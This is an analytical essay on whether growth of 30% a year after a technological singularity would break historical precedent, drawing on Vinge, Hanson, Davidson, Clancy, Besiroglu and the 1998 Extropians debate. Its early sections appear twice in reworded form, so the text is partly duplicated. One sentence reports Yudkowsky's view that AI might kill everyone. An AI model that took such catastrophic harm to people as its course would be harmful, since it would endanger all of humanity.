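# Economic Growth After a Technological Singularity and the Historical Record of Growth Rates

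## What is being asked, and how growth is measured

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the value of what an economy produces. In the richest countries, output per person has grown by about 2% a year for some 150 years. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He expected progress to become far more rapid after that point and existing models of the future to fail. Some later writers have put the growth rate at 30% a year or higher. The world economy has never grown that fast on record, and the question is whether this is evidence against such a rate after the Singularity.

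"Breaking precedent" can mean that growth sets a new maximum, or that the historical record stops being useful evidence about future growth. People disagree about the second. Growth of 30% would set a new maximum by definition, but this settles nothing, since world growth of 3% also set one when it arrived shortly after 1900. Suppose a town has 150 years of readings of its river. If a flood exceeds all of them, the readings are still the best guide to how likely that flood was. But if engineers remove a dam upstream, the old readings no longer describe how the river behaves, though the town's rainfall figures may still be useful.

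Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. On the precedent view, the record of bounded growth rates is strong evidence against explosive growth, even after AGI. On the regime-change view, growth stayed bounded because it needed human workers, and AGI removes that need, so the record is a poor guide to what follows. In *The Great Inflection?*, a written debate from the spring of 2023, the economist Matt Clancy leans towards the precedent view and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu towards the regime-change view.

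The precedent view is strongest when it starts from earlier technologies that people expected to change everything, and that did. Electricity, industrial chemistry and computers remade the material world, but Clancy argues that they barely show up on a chart of American growth. No large country has sustained growth much above 10% a year, even while copying technology that others had already invented. A forecast of 30% for the whole world is three times that rate, and the world as a whole has no more advanced economy to copy. Economists have also tested the models behind the forecast only on slow growth, and Clancy worries that simplifications harmless at familiar growth rates may cause large errors outside that range.

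On the regime-change view, a country can double its stock of machines by investing more, but it cannot double its engineers that way. Electricity and computers did not change this. We would therefore expect a century of steady growth whether or not growth would accelerate sharply once engineers could also be manufactured, so the historical record does not favor either hypothesis.

World growth has never been very high, which is a reason to doubt forecasts of 30% a year, but it has also risen enormously over time, which is a reason to take them seriously. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses estimates in which world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Davidson argues that an economist in 1750 who ruled out 3% because nobody had ever seen it would have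 been wrong. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks 30% is impossible because it is new, but a weaker one to someone who thinks it is unlikely, because "no tenfold rise any time soon" would have been a correct forecast in most centuries since 5000 BCE. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, takes both precedents seriously, starting from 150 years of stable American growth and still calling an acceleration "distinctly possible".

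### Output, output per person and doubling time

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, corrected for inflation. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, the plain-language companion to the longer study, writes it as a product:

GWP = number of people × average income per person

Total output doubles if either population or income per person doubles while the other stays the same. The extra income may come from more goods or from better ones. When the growth rates of population and income per person are small, they roughly add up, so 1% more people and 2% more income per person give about 3% more output.

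Economists often split income growth further into frontier growth and catch-up growth. Frontier growth is the growth of output per person in the richest, most technologically advanced economies. Catch-up growth is what poorer countries add by adopting existing methods. The distinction matters because the two sides of the argument tend to quote different series. The steady 2% is frontier growth per person, while the long acceleration is in GWP, which includes population growth.

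Doubling time is how long an economy takes to double in size at its current growth rate. For a yearly rate g, it is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. A common shortcut is to divide 70 by the percentage growth rate, which works well at 2% but is somewhat off at 30%.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years, starting from 1 | Where the rate comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 1.01 | World economy at some time between 5000 BCE and 1400, on Davidson's figures |
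| 2% | 35 years | 1.22 | Output per person at the frontier |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.34 | GWP over the past century or so |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 | Fastest sustained catch-up growth of a large country |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 | Usual threshold for explosive growth |
| 6.7 billion % | 2 weeks | a number with 79 digits | Within Robin Hanson's range for a next era |

The last row comes from a serious extrapolation. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson divides the past into growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly constant pace. It doubled every 900 years under farming and doubles every 15 or so under industry. If the next jump resembled the last two, he writes, the economy would double in somewhere between a week and a month. (His own premises give a slower range, since a 15-year doubling time sped up by 60 to 250 times becomes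 three months to three weeks.) *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also considers the possibility of peak growth with doubling times of days or weeks, by analogy with how fast living things can multiply. The 79-digit figure shows that a rate like this could only be a brief peak.

More modest rates are easier to picture. Ten years of 20% annual growth would multiply output by about 6.2. At 2%, the same increase would take about 92 years. Clancy rounds this to 90 years, which he remarks was enough time to get from covered wagons to rocket ships. Davidson notes that if growth were ten times as fast as today's, the electrification of Britain and the United States, which ran from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years, and going from the first commercial mobile phone to billions of smartphones would have taken about four.

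Ordinary growth rates also compound to large totals. At 3.5% a year, the world economy grows about thirtyfold in a century. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) cites the historian Ian Morris's observation that there are not enough resources to reach that output by scaling up the present economy. The essay argues that if just sustaining 3% growth at the frontier takes one profound transformation after another, a rate ten times higher should look even less plausible.

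### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

An economy grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays the same, so each doubling takes as long as the one before. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate rises over time, and hyperbolic when the rate rises with the size of the economy.

Suppose an economy's output takes 1,000 years to double, then 500, then 250, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. These durations sum to 2,000 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time and the curve reaches infinite output at a definite date. An observer would notice little for most of the period. Growth averages about 0.07% a year during the first doubling. After ten doublings, about 1,998 years have passed, output is 1,024 times its initial level, and the next doubling takes just under a year.

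Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give the general form. If Y is output, hyperbolic growth follows

dY/dt = k·Y^c, with c greater than 1.

Dividing both sides by Y shows that the growth rate is k·Y^(c−1). When c equals 1, the rate is constant whatever the size of the economy, so growth is exponential. When c equals 2, the rate doubles each time output doubles, as in the example above. With the same first doubling time, a smaller c above 1 delays the date at which output becomes infinite. At c = 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before it, so if the first takes 1,000 years, output becomes infinite after about 3,400 years instead of 2,000. Any c above 1 gives a finite date, because the doubling times shrink by a fixed proportion and their sum converges.

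Nobody takes the infinity literally. In the halving example, the twenty-first doubling of the world economy would take about eight hours. Robert Solow, one of the founders of modern growth theory, mocked models in which a quantity will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Davidson grants that finite resources cannot yield infinite output, but replies that good theories often hold only within limits. Newton's mechanics, for example, works well far below the speed of light but fails near it. On this reading, the infinity means that the equation must stop applying at some point before the date it gives for infinite output. I think this answers the charge of absurdity, but it leaves the important question open, because the equation alone doesn't determine whether it stops applying at 300% growth a year or at 5%.

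## What is being asked, and how growth is measured

Economic growth is the yearly rise in the value of what an economy produces. In the richest countries it has run at about 2% per person a year for some 150 years, and the world economy has never, on record, grown by tens of percent a year. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected progress to become far more rapid after that point and existing models of the future to fail. Some later writers have put growth after the Singularity at 30% a year or higher. The question is whether the lack of precedent for such growth is evidence against it.

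"Breaking precedent" can mean that growth sets a new maximum, or that the old record stops being useful evidence about what comes next. Growth of 30% would set a new maximum by definition, but that doesn't settle whether the record is still useful, which is where people disagree. World growth of 3% also set a new maximum when it arrived shortly after 1900. Suppose a town has 150 years of readings of its river. If a flood rose above the highest reading, the readings would still be the best guide to how likely such a flood was. If engineers removed a dam upstream, the old readings would no longer describe the river, though the town's rainfall figures might still be useful.

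Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. On the precedent view, the record of bounded growth rates is strong evidence against explosive growth even after AGI. On the regime-change view, the need for human workers kept growth bounded, and AGI removes that need, so the record is a poor guide to what follows. In *The Great Inflection?*, a written debate from the spring of 2023, economist Matt Clancy leans towards the precedent view and AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu leans towards the regime-change view.

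The precedent view is strongest when it starts from electricity, industrial chemistry and computers, which transformed the world but, as Clancy points out, are hardly visible on a chart of American growth. No large country has sustained growth much above 10% a year, even while copying technology already invented elsewhere. A forecast of 30% for the whole world is three times that rate, and the world as a whole has no more advanced economy to copy. Economists have also tested the models behind the forecast only on much slower growth, and Clancy worries that simplifications that are harmless at familiar growth rates may cause large errors at higher ones.

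The regime-change view starts from a limit that electricity and computers did not remove. A country can double its stock of machines by investing more, but it cannot double its number of engineers that way. Under this limit, one would expect a century of steady growth whether or not growth would take off once machines could do engineers' work, so the steady growth is not evidence for or against such a takeoff.

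History also offers a precedent against much faster growth, since growth rates have never been very high, and one for it, since they have risen enormously. Tom Davidson's (2021) report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, relies on estimates in which world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Davidson argues that an economist in 1750 who ruled out 3% because nobody had ever seen it would have been wrong. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks 30% is impossible because it is new, but a weaker one to someone who merely thinks it unlikely, because "no tenfold rise any time soon" would have been a correct forecast in most centuries since 5000 BCE. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, takes both precedents seriously, starting from 150 years of stable American growth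 and still calling an acceleration "distinctly possible".

### Output, output per person and doubling time

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, corrected for inflation. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, the plain-language companion to the longer study, writes it as a product:

GWP = number of people × average income per person

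Output doubles if the population doubles and income per person stays the same, or if income per person doubles and the population stays the same. The extra income may come from more goods or from better ones. When growth is slow, the two growth rates roughly add, so 1% more people and 2% more income per person give about 3% more output.

Economists often split income growth further into frontier growth, which is the growth of output per person in the richest, most technologically advanced economies, and catch-up growth, which poorer countries add by adopting existing methods. The distinction matters because the two sides of the debate tend to cite different series. The steady 2% is frontier growth per person, while the long acceleration usually refers to growth in GWP, which includes population growth.

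Doubling time is how long an economy takes to double at its current growth rate. For a yearly growth rate g, it is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. A common shortcut is to divide 70 by the percentage, which works well at 2% but is somewhat off at 30%.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years, starting from 1 | Where the rate comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 1.01 | World economy at some time between 5000 BCE and 1400, on Davidson's figures |
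| 2% | 35 years | 1.22 | Output per person at the frontier |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.34 | GWP since about 1900 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 | Roughly the fastest sustained catch-up growth of a large country |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 | Usual threshold for explosive growth |
| 6.7 billion % | 2 weeks | a number with 79 digits | Within Robin Hanson's range for a next era |

The last row comes from an extrapolation by the economist Robin Hanson. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he divides the past into growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly constant pace, every 900 years under farming and about every 15 under industry. If the next jump resembled the last two, he writes, the economy would soon double in somewhere between a week and a month. His premises give a slower range, since speeding up a 15-year doubling by 60 to 250 times yields three months to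 three weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also considers peak doubling times on the order of days or weeks, by analogy with how fast living things can multiply. The 79-digit figure suggests that such a rate could only be a brief peak.

Lower rates are easier to picture. Ten years of growth at 20% multiply output by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. At 2%, the same increase takes about 92 years. Clancy rounds this to 90 and notes that it was enough time to get from covered wagons to rocket ships. Davidson calculates that if change had come ten times as fast, as it might with growth at ten times today's rate, the electrification of Britain and the United States, which ran from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. Getting from the first commercial mobile phone to billions of smartphones would have taken about four.

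Ordinary growth rates also compound to large totals. At 3.5% a year, the world economy grows about thirtyfold in a century. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, cites the historian Ian Morris's observation that the world lacks the resources to reach that size by scaling up the present economy. The essay argues that if sustaining 3% growth at the frontier is already extremely hard, a rate ten times higher should seem even less plausible.

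### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

An economy grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays the same, so that every doubling takes as long as the one before. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate itself rises over time. It is hyperbolic when the rate rises in proportion to some positive power of the economy's size, and output would then become infinite at a finite date if the pattern continued.

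If an economy's output takes 1,000 years to double, then 500 years to double again, and each later doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. On this curve, output reaches infinity by the end of that period. An observer would notice little for most of that time. During the first doubling, output grows by about 0.07% a year. After ten doublings, which take about 1,998 years, output is 1,024 times its starting level, and the next doubling takes just under a year.

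Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give the general form. If Y is output and k a constant, hyperbolic growth follows

dY/dt = k·Y^c, with c greater than 1.

Dividing both sides by Y shows that the growth rate is k·Y^(c−1). When c equals 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. When c equals 2, as in the example above, the rate doubles each time output doubles. Any c above 1 makes output infinite at a finite date, because the doubling times shrink by a fixed proportion and their sum converges. A smaller c delays that date. At c = 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before it, so if the first takes 1,000 years, output becomes infinite after about 3,400 years instead of 2,000.

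Nobody expects output to become infinite. In the halving example, the twenty-first doubling of the world economy would take about eight hours. The economist Robert Solow objected that it is one thing for a quantity to pass any bound eventually and another for it to do so "before Christmas". Davidson grants that finite resources cannot yield infinite output, but replies that good theories often hold only within limits. Newton's mechanics, for example, fails near the speed of light but works well far below it. This answers the charge of absurdity, but the equation must still stop applying at some point before the date when output would become infinite, and there is no way to tell from the equation whether that happens at 300% growth a year or at 5%.

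### What counts as explosive

Growth can be explosive without being hyperbolic, since a constant 30% a year would be exponential. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, used "explosive economic growth" to mean a fast mode in which only the world's wealth limits investment. The usual threshold, from Davidson (2021), is GWP growth above 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had earlier defined "transformative AI" as AI that drives GWP growth to 20–30% a year. No theory singles out 30%; it is a round number well above the growth rate of even a good decade.

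Erdil and Besiroglu tightened the definition of explosive growth by requiring gross world product to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year, which excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut world output by 40% and output then grew by 50% in a year, it would still be at only 90% of its old peak. Clancy and Besiroglu also require growth to last, at a rate at least ten times the past century's annual rate for at least a decade. Clancy takes this to mean 20% a year because he starts from 2% growth per person, whereas Davidson's 30% starts from 3% growth in total world output.

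Takeoff speed can also be defined by the order of doublings. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, calls a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be unprecedented for the world economy.

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, debated on an email list whether output is the right measure at all. Hal Finney suspected that new ideas might leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them, so that growth figures would miss the change. Hanson replied that there have always been more ideas than anyone could implement, and that the pace of absorption has long limited growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial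 intelligence* (2026), which compares published growth scenarios, includes Eliezer Yudkowsky's expectation that growth stays at 5% a year until AI kills everyone. A Singularity in Vinge's sense could thus happen without explosive growth. The reverse might also happen, because Hanson's argument for explosive growth requires only machines that do most important mental tasks as well as people.

### Whether AGI comes, and how fast growth would then be

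Forecasts of AI and growth often combine the questions of whether AGI will arrive by some date and how fast the economy would grow if it did. According to the Conversable Economist blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Charles Jones expects only a modest addition to growth in the medium term, even with rapid progress in AI. This expectation covers the next decade or two and is compatible with very fast growth later.

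The kind of machine also matters. AGI as defined above covers cognitive work, while Jones asks what happens if machines can perform every task a human can, with AI doing the cognitive tasks and AI plus advanced robots doing the physical ones. An economy could have AGI for some time before it had those robots. Davidson requires something in between, AI that can replace people in most jobs, including frontier research, starting businesses, and running and upgrading factories.

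Davidson estimates separately whether sufficiently advanced AI will arrive and whether explosive growth would follow. He gave a probability of more than 30% to such AI arriving in time for explosive growth this century, and more than one in three to explosive growth if it did. Together these imply a probability of at least 10%, and his overall estimate in the same study is about 30%. In the 2023 debate, Besiroglu gave about 80% to AI with human-level generality and capability this century, and 65% to explosive growth once AI automates the vast majority of tasks. The product is 52%, in line with the "about even" odds in his paper with Erdil.

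Progress in AI since then is mainly relevant to the first number in each pair. The dispute over precedent is about the second, which Clancy put at 10% to 20% and Besiroglu at 65%, although both assumed machines with the same abilities.

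## What Vinge claimed and how his first critics answered

In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge lists a January 1983 opinion piece in Omni magazine as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He made the full argument ten years later in a paper he presented to a NASA symposium. The argument is about minds and includes very little about economies, so anyone who wants a growth forecast from it has to add the economics.

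### The argument of the 1993 essay

Vinge expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, based on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the previous decades. Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been saying this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is still in the future.

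Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" along with their users, people might work so closely with computers that the combination counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge didn't ask which would do most for growth, but the routes differ in how quickly they could produce more superhuman minds. A child with an improved brain would still take some twenty years to grow up, whereas anyone with enough hardware could copy a program in minutes.

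Vinge expected such minds to speed up progress, including progress in designing minds, so each generation might produce a smarter one in less time than the last took. He credited this idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 had defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. His definition does not specify how much better the next machine would be or how long it would take to design.

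Vinge expected a large speed-up by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test each variation in the world itself. People can test ideas in their heads, for example by imagining whether a branch will hold before climbing onto it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between people and the lower animals.

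Vinge described the Singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded". The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken of a singularity, in a conversation that his colleague Stan Ulam recalled in print in 1958. Von Neumann meant a point in accelerating technological change beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge's own Singularity required superhuman minds, and without them he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

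Vinge distinguished between weak superhumanity, a mind like ours that runs faster, and strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of dog life, run at high speed, would ever add up to a human insight. The distinction is awkward for his argument because his analogy with natural selection is mainly about speed. It therefore supports weak superhumanity, while the failure of our models depends on strong superhumanity, which he admitted was hard to describe. Near the end of the essay, he pictured minds that communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech, and that copy, merge, grow or shrink to suit the problem. Economists would have to decide what counts as a person before they could compute output per person for such a population.

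Vinge's essay contains no growth rate and no model of output, investment or labor. His phrase "exponential runaway" is imprecise, since ordinary growth is exponential too. The essay's few numbers are about other things, such as a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly than he does, or developments once thought to be "a million years" away that Vinge expected within a century. When he asked himself what would happen a month or two after the Singularity, he answered that he had only analogies. His discussion of the economy is about automation and competition. He expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs until technological unemployment finally became real, and he thought competition would defeat any attempt to ban the technology.

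Vinge also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. Some researchers suspected that a single neuron computes far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of 1993 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Hardware performance would then level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate their increasingly complex design work. The world would have very powerful machines and "an end of progress". Another century of growth at 2% would fit neither this standstill nor the runaway Singularity.

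### The 1998 comments

Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine one part of it closely, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and the argument continued on the Extropians email list for two weeks in September 1998. Hanson had also invited Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian, but none of the four commented, and Hanson himself provided most of the economics. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) later reprinted eight of the comments as a book chapter.

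The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that people used the word "singularity" for at least three separate claims: superintelligence (minds far more capable than ours will exist), verticality (progress will become so fast that its curve looks almost vertical) and unpredictability (nobody can know in advance what the world will then be like). He was "not at all sure" that unpredictability would hold, even if the other two claims were true. He predicted that superintelligent beings would spread into space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if several of them competed, economic reasoning would still explain some of what they did. Since people would create these beings, he expected the creators' values to do much to determine how things turned out. Bostrom also saw that if the future were strictly unpredictable, nobody could have a reason to steer towards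 a better outcome.

The physicist Michael Nielsen came to a similar conclusion by considering what it means to predict something. He took it to mean giving some outcomes a higher probability than others. Nobody could be certain who would win the American presidential election of 1996, but Clinton was far more likely to win than Dole. Nielsen added that any mind, however clever, must obey physical law, and that people keep finding new limits in old theories. In 1982, for example, physicists used quantum mechanics, a theory from the 1920s, to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. This is a good reply to the view that anything could happen after the Singularity, but it helps less with predicting growth. The speed of light is compatible with growth of either 3% or 30% a year, and Nielsen himself was unsure that anyone could say much about economic and political institutions.

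Max More, another of the commentators, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He was sure that human-level AI would arrive, but doubted that much smarter machines would quickly follow. He pointed out that human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to build anything smarter. He also argued that a machine that thinks faster than one person has no great advantage over a community of people who divide the work. It would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. To change the world, it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of them slower than itself. More's example was the office computer, which businesses used for decades before productivity visibly rose, because they first had to reorganize around it.

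Part of his objection, that people take time to cooperate and reorganize, applies only as long as the work needs people. The rest would hold whoever is in charge, because experiments take time to finish and factories take time to build. More allowed for this when he wrote that physical changes would take time unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology came before superintelligence. He also thought that a lone superintelligence would barely affect the economy, while millions of fast human-level minds working together would bring "impressively swift improvements", though no radical break.

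Hanson's comment argued that a single increase in the intelligence of people or machines would make some kinds of production cheaper and raise world output once, but would not raise the growth rate afterwards. Suppose such an increase makes the world economy 50% larger over ten years than it would otherwise have been. An economy that had been growing at 3% a year would grow at about 7% for the decade, then go back to 3%. To keep growth high, the improvements have to keep coming, and Hanson saw reasons why they might get harder. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so each further year of schooling adds less. Average IQ scores had risen for most of the twentieth century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law (the regular doubling of what a chip can do), because chips had become harder to design.

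### Vinge's replies

Vinge softened his claim about unpredictability. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. His intuition still favored the strong version, in which people could not understand superhuman minds at all, but he admitted that he had no decisive argument for it. He had also come to find a tamer picture more plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person's and makes decisions using extraordinarily good intuition. He said he had borrowed the word "singularity" for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed, and had never meant that anything would become infinite.

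This is a large concession in the dispute about precedent. If the old model fails and a more complicated one replaces it, economists can try to find the new model and ask which parts of the historical record help.

Vinge conceded less on speed. He called verticality "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence and still supported it with his 1993 analogy, from natural selection to human thought to fast machines. He expected the transition to be "superfast", though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. He also explained why none of it might happen. As a half-serious counterpart to Moore's law, he proposed that the effectiveness of software might rise only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each thousandfold increase in computing power would then improve programs by only the same fixed amount. He mentioned some signs that would show which way things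 were heading, such as lasting technological unemployment.

In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, a message to the list on 16 September, Vinge (1998) sorted the possibilities into a hard takeoff (an abrupt transition), a soft takeoff (a gradual one), and no Singularity. He then ranked some specific scenarios, though he called the exercise foolish. He put a very hard takeoff among large numbers of small networked machines first. He ranked no Singularity second, on the grounds that programmers might never learn to manage complexity. Two other routes tied for third, one in which computers amplify human intelligence and one in which humanity and its machines gradually grow into a single organism. He gave no probabilities, so we can't tell from the ranking whether he thought the hard takeoff more likely than everything else combined.

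Hanson gave up at this point. In the messages that Finney and colleagues exchanged, he wrote that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". He added that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how fast those changes would be, but that these were not part of his concept and he was not willing to defend them. That seems a little harsh, since Vinge had stated his analogy twice, but repeating it did not explain what it implied for the rate of progress.

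### Does faster thinking mean faster growth?

Hanson had asked exactly that a week earlier. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, thought that most people would accept that our descendants might become unimaginably advanced over a billion years. What made Vinge's view radical was that he expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson could find only one claim in the analogy that might support such a timetable, namely that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors involved. If progress means growth in world output, he saw two problems:

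- Growth rose greatly over the past hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while human brains ran no faster.
- Computers became enormously faster over the twentieth century, with little increase in growth.

He added that even if faster processors do speed up progress, Vinge would still have to say by how much for a given increase in processor speed.

Hal Finney, who had worked through both points on the list, replied that many things affect growth, so faster processors could matter without being the only cause. He suggested that computers might have made little difference so far because their total computing power was still so small compared with that of all human brains. Within a few decades computers would supply most of the total, and if they solved problems by methods as good as ours, the world's problem-solving ability might grow a thousandfold and then a millionfold. Hanson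 thought this might be a plausible way to think about growth. He estimated that the economy might double every two years if total computing power kept growing at its current pace even once it dominated the economy, but he was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge.

Doubling every two years means growing 41% a year, which would now count as explosive. Hanson was granting Finney's premises only for the sake of argument, but the exchange shows how far the dispute has moved since 1998, when the skeptic questioned whether 41% would be fast enough to count.

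Others tried to supply the analysis that Vinge had not. Hanson said he would settle for a consensus that Vinge had no coherent case. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Re: Singularity* that Vinge was busy and that someone else's analysis would count as well. Yudkowsky had already published one, and Hanson called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. In Yudkowsky's argument, human researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and then computers of equal ability take over the research. After two years they run twice as fast, so they make the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months. The doubling times add up to four years, after which computing power would be infinite.

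Hanson objected that the record of hardware did not fit. The world's population had tripled since 1930, and the doubling time of computer hardware had not fallen to match. He also doubted that twice as many researchers would halve it. A small extension of the sum shows how much depends on this. Keep the number of machine researchers fixed, and let each doubling need h times as much thought as the one before:

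time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × h / 2

| Thought needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Doubling times | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same (h = 1) | 2 years, 1 year, 6 months | Infinite after 4 years |
| 1.5 times | 2 years, 18 months, about 14 months | Infinite after 8 years |
| Twice | 2 years every time | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 times | 2 years, 3 years, 4.5 years | Growth slows |

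Machines that improve their own intelligence or speed can therefore produce runaway growth, steady growth or a slowdown, and feedback alone doesn't determine which. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the scenario as an illustration, not as a plausible situation. He expected the real change to be more abrupt, because machines would come to think better as well as faster. But nobody in the exchange had a measurement of h, and even runaway growth in computing power would not by itself mean runaway growth in everything else that people buy.

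### What survives the criticism

If all our models strictly fail at the Singularity, nobody can argue that growth will stay below 30% because it always has, but nobody has more reason to expect 30% than 3% or a collapse either. "Progress will be much more rapid" is itself a prediction about the world after the Singularity. Complete ignorance of that world could at most stop us from being confident that growth will remain low. (The Lucas critique in economics is a milder warning of this kind. It holds that relationships measured under one policy may break down under another.) Vinge's case for fast growth must therefore rest on his speed argument, which has to be judged against the evidence.

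Hanson's example of the long history of human brains shows that growth can rise without faster processors. It is also a problem for Vinge's analogy. People were already solving problems thousands of times faster than natural selection during the millennia when, on Davidson's figures, world growth had yet to reach 0.03% a year. That speed took most of human history to show up in growth. Faster thinking clearly does not bring fast growth by itself, though machines need not repeat the delay, because they would start with science, markets and electric power already in place.

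If brains did not speed up, something else must have raised growth, and the obvious candidates are the number of people and the knowledge they had built up. Machines that could do everything people do would add to the number of minds as well as to their speed, so this history is less of a problem for an argument based on the number of minds. Hanson allowed for something like this in his comment, where he expected spurts of growth if people could run human minds as software, partly because the supply of workers would no longer depend on how fast humans reproduce. In the same year he published a growth model that relies on investment rather than on superior intelligence.

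The history of computers shows that faster processors have little effect on growth while people do the rest of the work. Suppose a research project takes a hundred days: ten for calculation, fifty for people to think and confer, and forty for experiments to run. A computer of unlimited speed would save ten days at most, which fits the modest effect of computers on growth in the twentieth century. If machines also did the human work, and did it a hundred times faster, the project would take about forty days. A laboratory could also copy the machines to run many projects side by side, which it cannot do with its staff. No economy has tried this, so Hanson's example is not evidence against it. The experiments would still take forty days, though, and each extra project would need its own equipment and materials, so this part of More's objection applies to machines as much as to people.

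## Whether evidence from one regime carries over to another

Hanson's evidence that faster computers had not sped up growth came from an economy in which people did most of the work. Whether it applies to an economy where machines do most of it depends on why growth stayed slow. The record of 150 years of 2% growth is good evidence about the future if the conditions behind it persist, or if the ones that change had no effect on growth. Nobody can look up which conditions mattered, and two well-known pieces of advice about forecasting lead to different conclusions.

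### The outside view

Taking the outside view means forecasting from the results of similar past cases and ignoring the details of the present one. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives the example that people who want to know when they will finish their Christmas shopping should ask when they finished last year. In experiments, people who pictured where, when and how they would shop gave more optimistic and less accurate estimates. People who plan large projects also often predict them less accurately than outsiders who have seen similar projects but know none of the details.

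This counts against forecasts of 30% growth based on a detailed story about machines designing machines. But an outside view needs a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and people have put the Singularity into very different classes.

| Reference class | Who uses it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that people expected to change everything | Clancy | Growth stays near 2% per person |
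| Jumps from one growth mode to the next | Hanson | The economy doubles in weeks or months |
| Moore's law | Ray Kurzweil, as Yudkowsky recalls him in 2001 | Computing power keeps doubling on schedule |
| Beliefs in the coming of a new world | An online commenter whom Yudkowsky quotes | Nothing happens, since all such beliefs have failed so far |

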